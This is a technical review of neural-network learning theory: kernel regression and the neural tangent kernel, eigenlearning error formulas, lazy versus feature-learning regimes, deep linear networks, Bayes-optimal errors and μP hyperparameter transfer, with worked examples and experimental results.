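| Features | 50 | 90 | 99 | 101 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise multiplied by | 2 | 10 | 100 | 101 | 11 | 2 | 1.1 |

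When the number of features p equals the number of training examples n, only one set of weights fits the data exactly. Some combination of the features will hardly vary across the training examples, so fitting the noise requires very large weights along that combination, which cause large errors on other inputs. When p exceeds n, the minimum-norm fit can avoid such large weights.

Extra features do not help the fit recover the signal, however. When all p features have equal variance, a fit to n examples recovers only a fraction n/p of each coefficient. With 1,000 features and 100 examples, it leaves 90% of the target's variance unexplained. Beyond the peak, the fit predicts well only if the useful features have larger variances than the rest.

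*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) gives an example using Legendre polynomials, a standard family of increasingly wiggly curves. In their usual form, higher-degree polynomials have smaller typical values, so they need larger weights. The minimum-norm fit therefore explains the data mostly with low degrees and uses high degrees for the remainder. The result resembles Wilson's penalised polynomial, except that the scale of the features replaces the penalty. Across three target functions, models with fewer parameters than examples did well only with a carefully chosen number of polynomials. Beyond the peak, any sufficiently large number worked, and performance was much less sensitive to how strongly the scaling favoured low degrees.

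### From a network to a kernel

A neural network is not linear in its weights, but close to its starting weights θ₀ it is approximately so. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, with one entry per weight. If the approximation holds throughout training, the network is a linear regression whose features are the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀). These features can be complicated functions of the input x, but training does not change them.

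With squared loss, every step of gradient descent changes the weights by a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors. The total change is therefore Σⱼ aⱼ∇f(xⱼ; θ₀) for some numbers aⱼ, one for each example. Substituting this into the expansion gives

f(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + Σⱼ aⱼ K(x, xⱼ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

The function K is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It measures how much a training step that raises the output at x′ also raises the output at x. If training continues until the network fits every label yᵢ, the numbers aⱼ must solve the n linear equations

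Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) aⱼ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ₀).

This is kernel regression. The final weights no longer appear, and the prediction depends only on the kernel, the data and the starting function. Kernel ridge regression adds a constant δ, the ridge, to each K(xᵢ, xᵢ), which has much the same effect as stopping training early.

In the two-weight model, the gradient is the input. The single equation is 5a = 5, so a = 1. The prediction for the input (1, 3) is K((1, 3), (2, 1)) = 5, as before.

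The accuracy of the linear approximation depends on how far the weights must move. For example, the network f = abx has two weights, a and b, which both start at A, and training must raise their product ab by 1. The kernel is (a² + b²)xx′, and it grows by a fraction 1/A² during training. For A = 1 it doubles, so the linear approximation fails, but for A = 10 it changes by only 1%. Very wide networks with conventionally scaled starting weights resemble the A = 10 case because each of their many weights has to move only slightly. In their paper on learning mechanics, Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models are close to this regime during fine-tuning.

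### A formula for the test error

A kernel's eigenfunctions φᵢ correspond to the perpendicular directions in linear regression. Averaging K(x, x′)φᵢ(x′) over the inputs x′ gives λᵢφᵢ(x), where the eigenvalue λᵢ corresponds to the variance along a direction. The eigenfunctions are orthogonal, each with a mean square of 1, and the target is their sum weighted by coefficients vᵢ. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) gives the expected test error in three steps.

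1. Find the positive number κ that satisfies Σλᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ = n.
2. Calculate the learnability of each eigenfunction, Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).
3. The expected squared error on new examples, including the noise σ² in their labels, is

[n / (n − ΣLᵢ²)] × [Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²].

Learnability is the average fraction of a coefficient that training recovers. The second bracket therefore contains the part of the target that the fit misses, plus the noise. The first bracket is the factor by which overfitting multiplies both. With p equal eigenvalues, no ridge and p > n, this factor is p/(p − n), as in the account of double descent.

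Without a ridge, the learnabilities sum to exactly n, the number of training examples. The paper proves this for every training set, not just on average. The map from the target's coefficients to the learned ones is a projection of rank n, and the diagonal entries of a projection sum to its rank. Because this sum is fixed, increasing one eigenvalue reduces the learnability of the other eigenfunctions.

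The rest of the derivation is not rigorous, because it treats the eigenfunctions' values at the training inputs as independent Gaussian random numbers, which they are not. Peter Sollich published an equivalent formula in 2001, and physicists and statisticians have since rederived it several times, largely unaware of each other's work.

Applied to the earlier spectrum of 10 eigenvalues of 1 and 1,000 of 0.01, with 20 examples and no ridge, the first step is

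10/(1 + κ) + 10/(0.01 + κ) = 20.

The solution is κ ≈ 0.70, so the learnability is 0.59 in the first group and 0.014 in the second. The second group is so large that it still takes 14 of the 20 available units of learnability. The sum of the squared learnabilities is about 3.67, so the overfitting factor is 20/(20 − 3.67) ≈ 1.22. If the target has unit power (Σvᵢ² = 1), all in the first group, and there is no noise, the expected error is 1.22 × (1 − 0.59)², or about 0.21. A target in the second group would have an error of 1.19, worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero.

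| Examples | κ | Learnability, first group | Learnability, second group | Overfitting factor | Error without noise | Error with noise of variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.014 | 1.22 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.091 | 1.20 | 0.0099 | 0.022 |
| 500 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.0002 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 101 | 0.000001 | 1.01 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.020 |

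With 100 examples, overfitting increases the error from noise by about 20%, which agrees with the estimate from effective ranks. With 1,000 examples, nearly as many as there are eigenvalues, the model is much worse, and the same noise produces an error 46 times as large. A ridge of about 4.9 would reduce that error from 1.01 to 0.014.

### Tests on networks and images

The formula assumes a kernel, so it needs to be checked against finite networks. Simon and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 units on three artificial domains and on two-category versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The predicted errors and learnabilities closely matched those of both the networks and exact kernel regression. In a further experiment on one artificial domain, the predictions remained informative down to a width of 50. The match was worse at higher learning rates, as expected of an approximation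 that assumes small changes.

Alexander Wei and colleagues found excellent agreement between similar equations and kernel regression on CIFAR-100, using tangent kernels taken from a modern image network. This supports the formula for realistic kernels, but the regression still used a fixed kernel.

The formula also accounts for a puzzling result that Nakkiran and colleagues reported in 2020. If training stops after a given number of steps, a network's test error hardly depends on the size of its training set, unless the set is so small that the network has already fitted it. In kernel regression, n/δ acts as the training time. While this time is short, κ is close to δ/n whatever the size of the data set, so extra examples do not help. Once training is long enough, the number of examples determines κ and further training does not help. Kernel regression on MNIST produced curves very like those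 of a deep image network on CIFAR-10. Because the data and models differ, this similarity supports the explanation but does not test the formula's numerical predictions.

The formula has a practical weakness as a predictive law. In the image experiments, its eigenvalues and target coefficients came from decomposing a kernel matrix for about 10,000 images. This calculation takes about as long as running the kernel regression, which would let an engineer measure the test error directly.

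### Predictions from the statistics of the data

*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) removed the need to decompose the kernel. The method applies to rotation-invariant kernels, which give the same value when both inputs undergo the same rotation. These include the tangent kernels of fully connected networks at infinite width.

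The method uses the variances γᵢ of the data along its principal directions. It approximates each eigenfunction by a product of Hermite polynomials, a standard family of polynomials that are orthogonal for Gaussian data. The eigenvalue of a product with degree αᵢ in direction i and total degree ℓ is

λ = c_ℓ × γ₁^α₁ × γ₂^α₂ × …,

where c_ℓ depends only on the kernel and the typical length of the inputs. For example, suppose two directions have variances 1 and 0.25, and each extra degree reduces c_ℓ by a factor of 16. Relative to the constant function, the eigenvalues are then 1/16 for the first coordinate, 1/64 for the second, 1/256 for the quadratic in the first and 1/1,024 for the product of the two. Kernel regression learns the functions in this order as the training set grows.

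The approximation is provably exact for Gaussian data in two limits, one with an increasingly wide Gaussian kernel and the other with coefficients c_ℓ that fall off increasingly fast. Real images are not Gaussian, but the approximation worked well on CIFAR-5m (over five million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and small ImageNet pictures. Combined with the test-error formula, it predicted learning curves for tasks such as separating vehicles from animals or odd digits from even ones. For polynomial targets on ImageNet, it also predicted, without a fitted constant, how many examples kernel regression needed to reach an error of 0.5.

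The paper describes three ways the method can fail. The kernel can be too narrow, which gives high-degree polynomials eigenvalues that are too large. Some kernels, including the tangent kernel of networks with the common ReLU activation, also require data of high effective dimension. This dimension is (Σγᵢ)²/Σγᵢ², the same quantity as Rₖ with k = 0, and for a similar kernel a value of about 20 was usually enough. The original CIFAR-5m images had a value of only about 9. For the tangent-kernel experiments, the researchers therefore evened out the variances somewhat and rescaled every image to the same length, so those predictions are for preprocessed images. The data must also be close enough to Gaussian, although the paper has no precise measure of this. The predictions were less accurate on MNIST than on the more complex image sets, and less accurate still on a table of mushroom characteristics.

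The method also needs a lot of labelled data. Each prediction uses the target's coefficients, which the researchers estimated from 80,000 labelled examples. They aim to predict the results of training on up to that many examples, so the method does not forecast the results of training on a larger labelled data set. However, one set of measurements can be reused for many kernels and hyperparameters. The full calculation uses six approximations, and the researchers checked its accuracy by experiment but did not prove a bound on the total error.

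### Fixed features need too much data

The kernel regime leaves out networks' ability to adapt their features to the task. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that linearised models therefore tend to overestimate how much data a network needs.

The conservation law shows how large the overestimate can be. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions, and the target is a cubic function of one unknown direction, adjusted to be uncorrelated with all polynomials of lower degree. There are 171,600 linearly independent functions of this type. A rotation-invariant kernel treats them all equally, so with n training examples each has a learnability of at most n/171,600. The expected test error is at least (1 − L)², where L is the target's learnability. With 17,160 examples, L is at most 0.1 and the error is at least 0.81, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Yet specifying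 the target's direction takes only 100 numbers. Networks that adapt their features can exploit this, and theorists have proved that they need fewer examples than kernel methods on targets with such hidden structure.

For some functions, the number of examples a kernel needs grows exponentially with the number of input bits. One such function is parity, which is whether a string of d bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Simon, Dickens and their co-authors show that, for odd d, any rotation-invariant kernel needs at least 2^(d−2) examples to reduce the squared error to 0.25. For 31 bits, that is over 500 million examples. A very short program can compute parity, so the kernel's inductive bias is not a general preference for functions with short descriptions.

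*The Eigenlearning Framework* suggests using its theory in safety research to study whether a kernel method learns the intended function or a simpler, undesirable one. The eigenvalues would help predict the outcome before training, but only for a learner with fixed features.

Some of the kernel theory also applies to feature-learning networks. Karkada and colleagues trained such networks on Hermite polynomials of Gaussian data and of CIFAR-5m images, and recorded how long each polynomial took to learn. The kernel eigenvalues correctly predicted the order in which the polynomials were learned, but not how long each took. In the kernel regime, training time is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the polynomial's eigenvalue, so a polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller takes 100 times as long to learn. In the feature-learning networks, training time was proportional to 1/√λ, so the same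 polynomial would take only ten times as long. This relationship held when they varied the width, depth, learning rate and batch size, but the exponent changed when they rescaled the network's output to make its features adapt more or less. They measured the square-root relationship and did not derive it from the kernel theory.

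## Solved models of networks that learn features

Kernel theory describes networks with fixed features and overestimates how much data practical networks need. Theorists can also solve some models in which the features change during training. But some of these models can compute only linear functions, and most assume artificial data.

### One network in two regimes

A network's features stay almost fixed in the kernel (or lazy) regime and adapt to the data in the feature-learning (or rich) regime. Lavie and colleagues describe the effective kernel in the rich regime as moving towards the target function during training.

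Very wide networks are often lazy because of how their output is scaled, not because of width itself. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) moved a finite network from feature learning to lazy training by multiplying its output by a large constant α. Suppose the output starts at zero and has to reach 1. With α = 1,000, the output before multiplication has to change by only 0.001, so the weights hardly move and the network stays close to its linear approximation. Over a fixed training time, the distance the weights travel shrinks like 1/α, and the gap between their path and that of the linearised model shrinks like 1/α².

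For squared loss, training is lazy if the following number is far below 1:

κ = (initial distance from the target) × (curvature) / (slope)².

The slope and curvature are the sizes of the output's first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. For the earlier example f = abx, with x = 1 and both weights starting at A, κ is 1/(2A²). This is 0.5 for A = 1, where the linear approximation failed, and 0.005 for A = 10, where it worked.

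The researchers trained VGG-11, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with α = 1, 10, 100 and so on up to 10 million. They subtracted the network's initial output so that every run started from zero, and divided the loss by α² to keep the training speeds comparable. Test accuracy fell as α grew and then levelled off. In a second experiment they used wider networks, with these results:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
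|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, lazy (α = 10 million) | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy (α = 10 million) | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Linear classifier on hand-designed features | not given | 82.3% |
| Linear classifier on random features | not given | 84.2% |
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |

The gap of about 30 points between lazy and standard training overstates the value of learned features. The lazy networks did not fit their training data, because learning is extremely slow in some directions of the linearised problem. Random features, which are also fixed, reached 84.2%. Relative to that figure, feature learning added 5 to 7 points on this task, although the architectures differ too much for a precise comparison.

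In a smaller experiment, Simon and colleagues repeated one of Chizat's tests, training a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. With α = 0.1, the larger network's weight vectors grow and cluster around the three directions used by the smaller one. With α = 30, they barely move, even though the loss falls.

### Deep linear networks

A network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps computes y = W₂W₁x. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) explains that such a network can represent only linear functions, but that the hidden layer greatly changes its training dynamics. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves these dynamics for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance.

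Under this assumption, everything the network can learn is in the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, each of which links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs with a strength s. If the starting weights line up with the modes, the modes do not affect each other. Each mode then has one number for the first layer, a, and one for the second, b. Gradient descent with small steps gives

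τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The network has learned the mode when the product u = ab equals s. By the product rule,

τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u).

If a and b start equal, they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2u and

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

At first u grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, and it levels off as it approaches s. The time taken to go from u₀ to u is

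t = (τ/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))].

With τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 4 is halfway learned at t = ln(3,999)/8 ≈ 1.04, and a mode of strength 1 at t = ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45. When the strong mode is halfway learned, the weak one has reached only 0.008. The loss therefore falls in steps separated by plateaus.

This ordering comes from the hidden layer. Without it, the equation is τ du/dt = s − u, and every mode that starts at zero is halfway learned at t ≈ 0.69τ, whatever its strength s.

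The ordering also depends on the starting weights. The difference c = a² − b² never changes during training, so a² + b² = √(c² + 4u²). If c is 100, this factor rises only from 100 to 100.3 while the network learns the mode of strength 4, and both modes are halfway learned at about t = 0.007. This near-constant factor puts the network in the kernel regime. The starting weights therefore determine whether this solvable model is in the kernel regime or the feature-learning regime.

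In the feature-learning regime, a network that stops training early has learned the strong modes and little of the weak ones. This helps prediction if the weak modes are mostly noise. If the hidden layer has fewer units than there are modes, a network trained from almost any initialisation ends up learning only the strongest modes.

Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features from an artificial family tree. The formula approximated the results reasonably well for linear networks with small random starting weights and for nonlinear networks with tanh activations. They warned that the match with nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem.

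Daniel Kunin and colleagues describe a similar sequence for nonlinear networks in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025). When a two-layer network starts with tiny weights, most hidden units are dormant, contributing almost nothing to the output. Training then alternates between two stages. In the slow stage, dormant units turn towards the feature that would best reduce the remaining error, until one grows large enough to become active. In the fast stage, the active units adjust together to minimise the loss, and the next slow stage starts from the error that is left. For linear networks, this gives the strongest-first order. For networks that learn addition on a clock face, it predicts that wave-like features appear one frequency at a time, in an order set by how the numbers are encoded. The description is an idealisation that becomes accurate as the starting weights shrink towards zero.

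### Targets that depend on a few directions

Nonlinear targets are harder to analyse, but many become tractable if they depend on only a few directions in the input. A multi-index model has the form

y = g(u₁·x, …, u_r·x),

where the number of directions r is much smaller than the number of inputs d. With r = 1, it is a single-index model. An example is the cubic function of one unknown direction that a kernel needed about 170,000 examples to learn in 100 dimensions. A network that learns features can first find the relevant directions and then fit g in only r dimensions.

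To see how gradient descent finds a direction, take a single-index target g(u·x) with Gaussian inputs and one hidden unit σ(w·x), where u and w have length 1. If we expand both functions in Hermite polynomials, the average product of the target and the unit's output is

c₁(u·w) + c₂(u·w)² + c₃(u·w)³ + …,

apart from a constant. Each c depends on how much of that degree the two functions contain. Gradient descent tends to rotate w so as to increase this sum. In 100 dimensions, a random w has an overlap u·w of about 0.1. If the target has a linear part, the pull towards u is c₁ from the start. If its lowest part has degree two, the pull is 2c₂ × 0.1, and if the lowest part has degree four, the pull is only 4c₄ × 0.001. The training set must be large enough for this pull to stand out from the sampling noise in the gradient, so targets without low-degree parts need many more examples.

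One proof that Simon and colleagues cite, by Alex Damian and colleagues in 2022, concerns polynomials of degree p that depend on r directions in a space of d inputs. A two-layer network needs on the order of d²r + dr^p examples to learn them, compared with d^p for a kernel. With 100 inputs, one relevant direction and degree four, the network needs about 10,000 examples and the kernel 100 million, ignoring constants.

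The theorem applies only to Gaussian inputs and to targets that have a quadratic part in every relevant direction, which excludes a purely cubic target. It also assumes a simplified training procedure that takes one large step on the first layer and then fits the second.

### The neural feature ansatz

Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that trained networks select features according to a single formula, the neural feature ansatz. (An ansatz is an assumed form that researchers adopt and then test.) For a first layer with weight matrix W, it is

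WᵀW ∝ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, not the weights. The left side measures how strongly the layer amplifies each input direction, and the right side measures how strongly the network's output responds to each direction. For a single-index target that the network has learned, every gradient points along u, so the formula implies that the first layer amplifies only u. For later layers, the gradient is with respect to that layer's own input.

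The formula also lets kernel methods learn features without training a network. One fits a kernel predictor, calculates the right side of the formula, uses the result to rescale the inputs, and repeats.

The linear network can test how exact the ansatz is. For each mode, the left side is a² and the right side is u² = a²b². If both layers start equally small, then a² = u, so after training the left side is 4 and 1 for the two modes, while the right side is 16 and 1. The left side is therefore proportional to the square root of the right side. The original formula, without the square root, is nearly exact if the second layer starts much larger than the first and barely changes, because b² is then almost the same for every mode. If the first layer starts much larger, a² is almost the same for every mode and the formula fails.

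The evidence from trained networks is mostly high correlations between the entries of the two matrices. This test is lenient. In the equal-start example, the correlation is 0.98 even though the ratio between the modes is 4 on one side and 16 on the other. Simon and colleagues reasonably class the ansatz as an empirical law rather than a solved model.

### The best achievable error

*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) calculates the best performance any training method could achieve, whereas proofs about gradient descent give the number of examples that suffice for that one method. The paper considers networks whose width is proportional to the input dimension d, with training set size proportional to d², so the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights.

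In these models, a "teacher" network with random weights labels Gaussian inputs and adds some noise. A "student" network has the same architecture, and its designer knows the noise level and the distribution of the teacher's weights, but not the weights themselves. Bayes' rule then assigns a probability to every possible setting of the student's weights, given the data. Averaging the predictions of all these settings, weighted by their probabilities, gives the lowest expected squared error that any method can achieve.

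Nobody can compute this average directly for a large network. The researchers used the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets that compares several independent samples of the student's weights. It reduces the problem to a few overlaps, which measure how closely two networks agree. The method is not a rigorous proof, and it relies on the assumption that the outputs of these networks on a new input are jointly Gaussian, which simulations supported. For one hidden layer whose output weights v have mean zero and mean square one, the best achievable error, not counting the noise, is

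½μ₂²(1 − R) + Σ (μ_ℓ²/ℓ!) × (1 − average of v²Q(v)^ℓ), with the sum over ℓ ≥ 3.

The μ_ℓ are the Hermite coefficients of the activation function. R is the overlap between the quadratic parts of the student and the teacher. Q(v) is the overlap between the incoming weights of student and teacher hidden units with output weight v. The formula has no linear term because this much data is enough to learn the linear part perfectly.

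The student can learn the quadratic part without matching any individual teacher unit. It can learn the higher-degree parts only if its units align with the teacher's, which is called specialisation. A tanh activation has no quadratic part, so extra data does not reduce the error until n/d² reaches a threshold, where the error drops suddenly. Units with larger output weights specialise first. With two hidden layers, the first specialises before the second, and deeper teachers require more data per layer.

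The experiments also included students trained with Adam, a widely used variant of stochastic gradient descent. When all the teacher's output weights were equal, the students' error fell quickly and then plateaued. For tanh, the plateau was close to the error that the theory predicts for a student without specialisation. For ReLU, it was twice that error, as the theory predicts for a single random sample of the student's weights. An average of m samples has 1 + 1/m times the error of the full average, and a student with five times as many hidden units as the teacher did about as well as an average of five samples.

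The number of updates needed to leave the plateau grew exponentially with d. In these cases the data contain enough information for a much lower error, but ordinary training cannot extract it in a practical amount of time. The experiments did not settle whether training is equally hard when the output weights vary continuously.

The theory therefore predicts the heights of the plateau and the optimum but not the path of training, so it took experiments to find where Adam would stop. The simulations that confirmed the optimum mostly used a sampling algorithm that started from the teacher's own weights, which are unavailable in practice. The formulas may also be approximate for activations with a quadratic part. In one special case they appear to disagree slightly with a rigorous result, although Barbier and colleagues think numerical error could be the cause.

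### Artificial and real data

The main objection to these models is that their data are artificial. Natural images and text are not Gaussian, and random networks do not produce their labels.

Barbier and colleagues tested half of this objection by replacing the Gaussian inputs with MNIST digits, reduced to 12 by 12 pixels. Their theory, which used only the covariance of the pixels, predicted the best achievable error well except for small training sets, where a few dominant directions in the images probably caused the discrepancy. The labels still came from a random network, so the experiment did not test the theory on digit recognition.

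The linear network also offers an explanation for the 1/√λ learning times that Karkada and colleagues measured in feature-learning networks on CIFAR-5m images. In a linear network, an input direction with variance λ has a correlation s with the output that is proportional to √λ, if the target's dependence on that direction has a fixed size. Learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s, and therefore to 1/√λ. The networks in the experiment were nonlinear, so this explanation is only an analogy.

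Word embeddings provide a more complete test on real data. The word2vec method assigns each word a vector, so that the inner product of two vectors reflects how often the words occur near each other. In 2025, Karkada and other co-authors solved a close approximation to it. If P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies, the inner products are trained to match

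M_ij = 2(P_ij − P_iP_j) / (P_ij + P_iP_j).

This is zero for words that occur together as often as chance would suggest, and 2/3 for words that occur together twice as often as that. The eigenvectors of M act as the modes, and training from small weights learns them one at a time, strongest first, as in the linear network. On text from Wikipedia, the approximation behaved much like ordinary word2vec, both during training and on tests such as completing analogies. The leading modes corresponded to recognisable topics. Because M can be calculated from counts of word pairs before training starts, the theory makes a prediction from natural data, though for a model far simpler than a modern language model.

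In 2026, Karkada and different co-authors used the same approach to explain why the vectors for the months lie roughly on a circle. If the chance that two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the eigenvectors of the 12 by 12 matrix for the months are sine and cosine waves. The sine and cosine with the longest wavelength place the months around a circle in calendar order. Large language models have similar circles, but the proof covers only word embeddings.

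All these successes on real data rely on pairwise statistics, either the covariances of pixels or the counts of word pairs, but recognising an object or following an argument depends on more than pairs. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that each nonlinear model captures only part of the dynamics and that no common framework yet unites the models.

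## Infinite width and depth, and settings that carry over from small to large models

A practical network is too complicated to solve exactly, but some of its behaviour becomes simpler as it grows. A unit in a wide layer adds up signals from thousands of other units, and a sum of many random terms is more predictable than any one of them. In the limit of infinite width, theorists can track the distribution of a layer's units instead of each unit individually.

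The infinite-width limit depends on how the initial weights and learning rates change with width. One scaling freezes the network's internal features. Another lets them change during training, and also lets engineers tune a learning rate on a small model and apply it, with a known correction, to a large one.

### Counting powers of width

Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues explain the difference in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) with a network that has one hidden layer of n units, a single input number x and no nonlinear step:

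f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ)x.

The calculation needs only two facts about sums. A sum of n terms of size 1 has size about √n if the signs are random, and about n if the signs are all the same.

In standard practice, each uᵢ starts with a size of about 1 and each vᵢ with a size of about 1/√n, so the initial output has a size of about 1. One gradient step changes vᵢ by θuᵢ and uᵢ by θvᵢ, where θ combines the learning rate, the error and the input. The new output is

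f(x) = (Σvᵢuᵢ + θΣuᵢ² + θΣvᵢ² + θ²Σuᵢvᵢ)x.

The terms of Σuᵢ² are all positive, so they add up to about n. A single step therefore changes the output by about 256θ at width 256 and 4,096θ at width 4,096, and training diverges.

One remedy is to divide the learning rate by n, so that the output changes by about θ at any width. But each uᵢ then changes by only θvᵢ/n, which is about θn^(−3/2). With θ = 1, that is 1/4,096 at width 256 and 1/262,144 at width 4,096. As n goes to infinity, this scaling puts the network in the kernel regime, where its features, the products uᵢx, do not change. The output still changes because the n tiny changes to the vᵢ all push it in the same direction.

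The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, starts each vᵢ at a size of about 1/n instead of 1/√n. It multiplies the learning rate by n for the uᵢ and divides it by n for the vᵢ. Each uᵢ now changes by θnvᵢ, or about θ, so the features change by the same amount at every width. The change in the output is

(θ/n)Σuᵢ² + θnΣvᵢ² ≈ θ + θ,

with equal contributions from the two layers. The initial output shrinks like 1/√n, which does no harm because the first step gives it a normal size.

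*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) proves a general version for deep networks whose initial weights and learning rates scale as powers of the width n. Training changes the features by an amount proportional to n^(−r). As long as training neither blows up nor gets stuck at its starting point, the network either learns features (r = 0) or is in the kernel regime (r > 0), but not both. The theorem needs a nonlinear activation, because a linear network that trains only its first layer satisfies both definitions. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the result to Adam and similar optimisers, although the limit with frozen features is then no longer an ordinary kernel method. Pretraining achieves nothing in that limit because it cannot build features for later tasks.

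### The rules for each layer

The same counting gives a rule for every layer. In the table, n is the width, d is the number of inputs, and η is the learning rate that an engineer tunes.

| Weights | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, μP | Learning rate under μP, stochastic gradient descent | Learning rate under μP, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1/d | 1/d | ηn | η |
| Hidden | 1/n | 1/n | η | η/n |
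| Output | 1/n | 1/n² | η/n | η/n |

Standard practice uses the same η in every layer. Under μP, biases start at zero and use the same learning rates as input weights. Transformers, the architecture of most language models, need one more change. Their attention layers compare pairs of vectors by an inner product, which engineers usually divide by the square root of the vectors' dimension. Under μP they divide by the dimension itself, because training correlates the two vectors, which makes their inner product grow in proportion to the dimension.

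The rules for Adam differ because it rescales each weight's gradient, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate regardless of the gradient's size. A hidden unit sums n weighted inputs, and the changes to its n weights tend to push the sum in the same direction. The sum therefore changes by about n times the learning rate, so the learning rate has to shrink like 1/n. A unit in the input layer sums only d weighted inputs, and d stays fixed as the network widens, so the learning rate for its weights doesn't need to shrink.

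Suppose tuning with Adam at width 256 gives a best learning rate of 0.008 for every layer. In a network 16 times wider, at width 4,096, the input weights keep that rate, while the hidden and output weights use 0.008/16 = 0.0005. If the width-256 network uses the standard initialisation, the standard deviation of the hidden weights falls from 1/16 to 1/64 in the wider network, and that of the output weights falls from 1/16 to 1/256.

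No single learning rate would work for every layer. At 0.008, each step would change the hidden units 16 times too much, and at 0.0005, the input layer would learn 16 times too slowly. This is why Yang and his co-authors expect a wide μP network to beat a standard one, even one with a tuned learning rate. It did in their test with a transformer of width 8,192.

### The transfer experiments of 2022

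For a network with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate under the standard parameterisation changed by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. Under μP, the best rate at width 128 was still the best at 8,192. The researchers then tuned small versions of four larger models and copied the settings to the full-size models. Two of the models translate between German and English and are scored by BLEU, which measures how closely their output matches a reference translation (higher is better). The other two are language models, scored by loss (lower is better).

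| Large model | Model used for tuning | Compute spent on tuning | Result with transferred settings | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 40 million parameters | 4 million | same as for direct tuning | median BLEU 35.33 | 35.00 with direct tuning |
| Translation, 211 million | 15 million | same as for direct tuning | median BLEU 26.34 | 26.40 with the software's default settings |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | one BERT-large training run | loss 1.683 | 1.731 with published settings |
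| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | 7% of the training run | loss 1.98 | 2.03 with published settings |

In the first three cases, the researchers also copied settings between models with standard scaling, and training diverged.

The GPT-3 experiment has the most impressive result but also the most confounds. It transferred settings from width 256 to width 4,096, and the resulting model performed about as well as a published one with 13 billion parameters. But the comparison run mistakenly used a different form of attention, and the μP model needed higher numerical precision because it kept diverging at the precision of the comparison run. Some of the improvement may therefore come from these differences rather than from the learning rate. The BERT result is better evidence for transfer, though the small model in that experiment was also shallower, and the theory of width does not cover changes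 in depth.

As a predictive law, μP gives the best learning rate for a large run in advance, but not the loss the run will reach. The conditions under which it works are known from experiment. Settings generally transferred if the small model was at least about 256 wide and four layers deep, and trained for at least about 5,000 steps. The best initial size of the weights did not transfer well between depths, and the researchers did not expect dropout or weight decay to transfer, because the right amount of regularisation depends on the size of the data set. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, cites later experiments by Lingle that confirmed the method but showed that it is sensitive to details of the architecture.

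### Depth

Most deep networks are residual, which means that each block adds a correction to a running vector h instead of replacing it. With L blocks, a scaling factor keeps the total under control:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + L^(−α) F(h(ℓ)).

Before training, the corrections point in random directions and their sum is about √L times the size of a single correction, so α must be at least ½. As L grows, the running vector takes a random walk through the layers if α = ½ and changes smoothly from layer to layer if α = 1. Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

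Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, argue for α = 1 by counting powers of depth. Consider a block with two weights, F(h) = w₂w₁h. If a training step changes both weights by Δ, the block's contribution changes by

L^(−α)(w₁ + w₂)Δh + L^(−α)Δ²h.

The changes from the L blocks point in a common direction, so each should be about 1/L in size. The first term has this size if Δ is proportional to L^(α−1). The second term then shrinks relative to the first by a factor of L^(α−1). At α = ½ and 100 blocks, that factor is 0.1, and it keeps falling with depth. As it falls, each block becomes closer to linear in its own weights, and so becomes lazy. At α = 1, the ratio of the two terms is the same at any depth. Dey and his co-authors call this scaling CompleteP and describe their argument as a heuristic.

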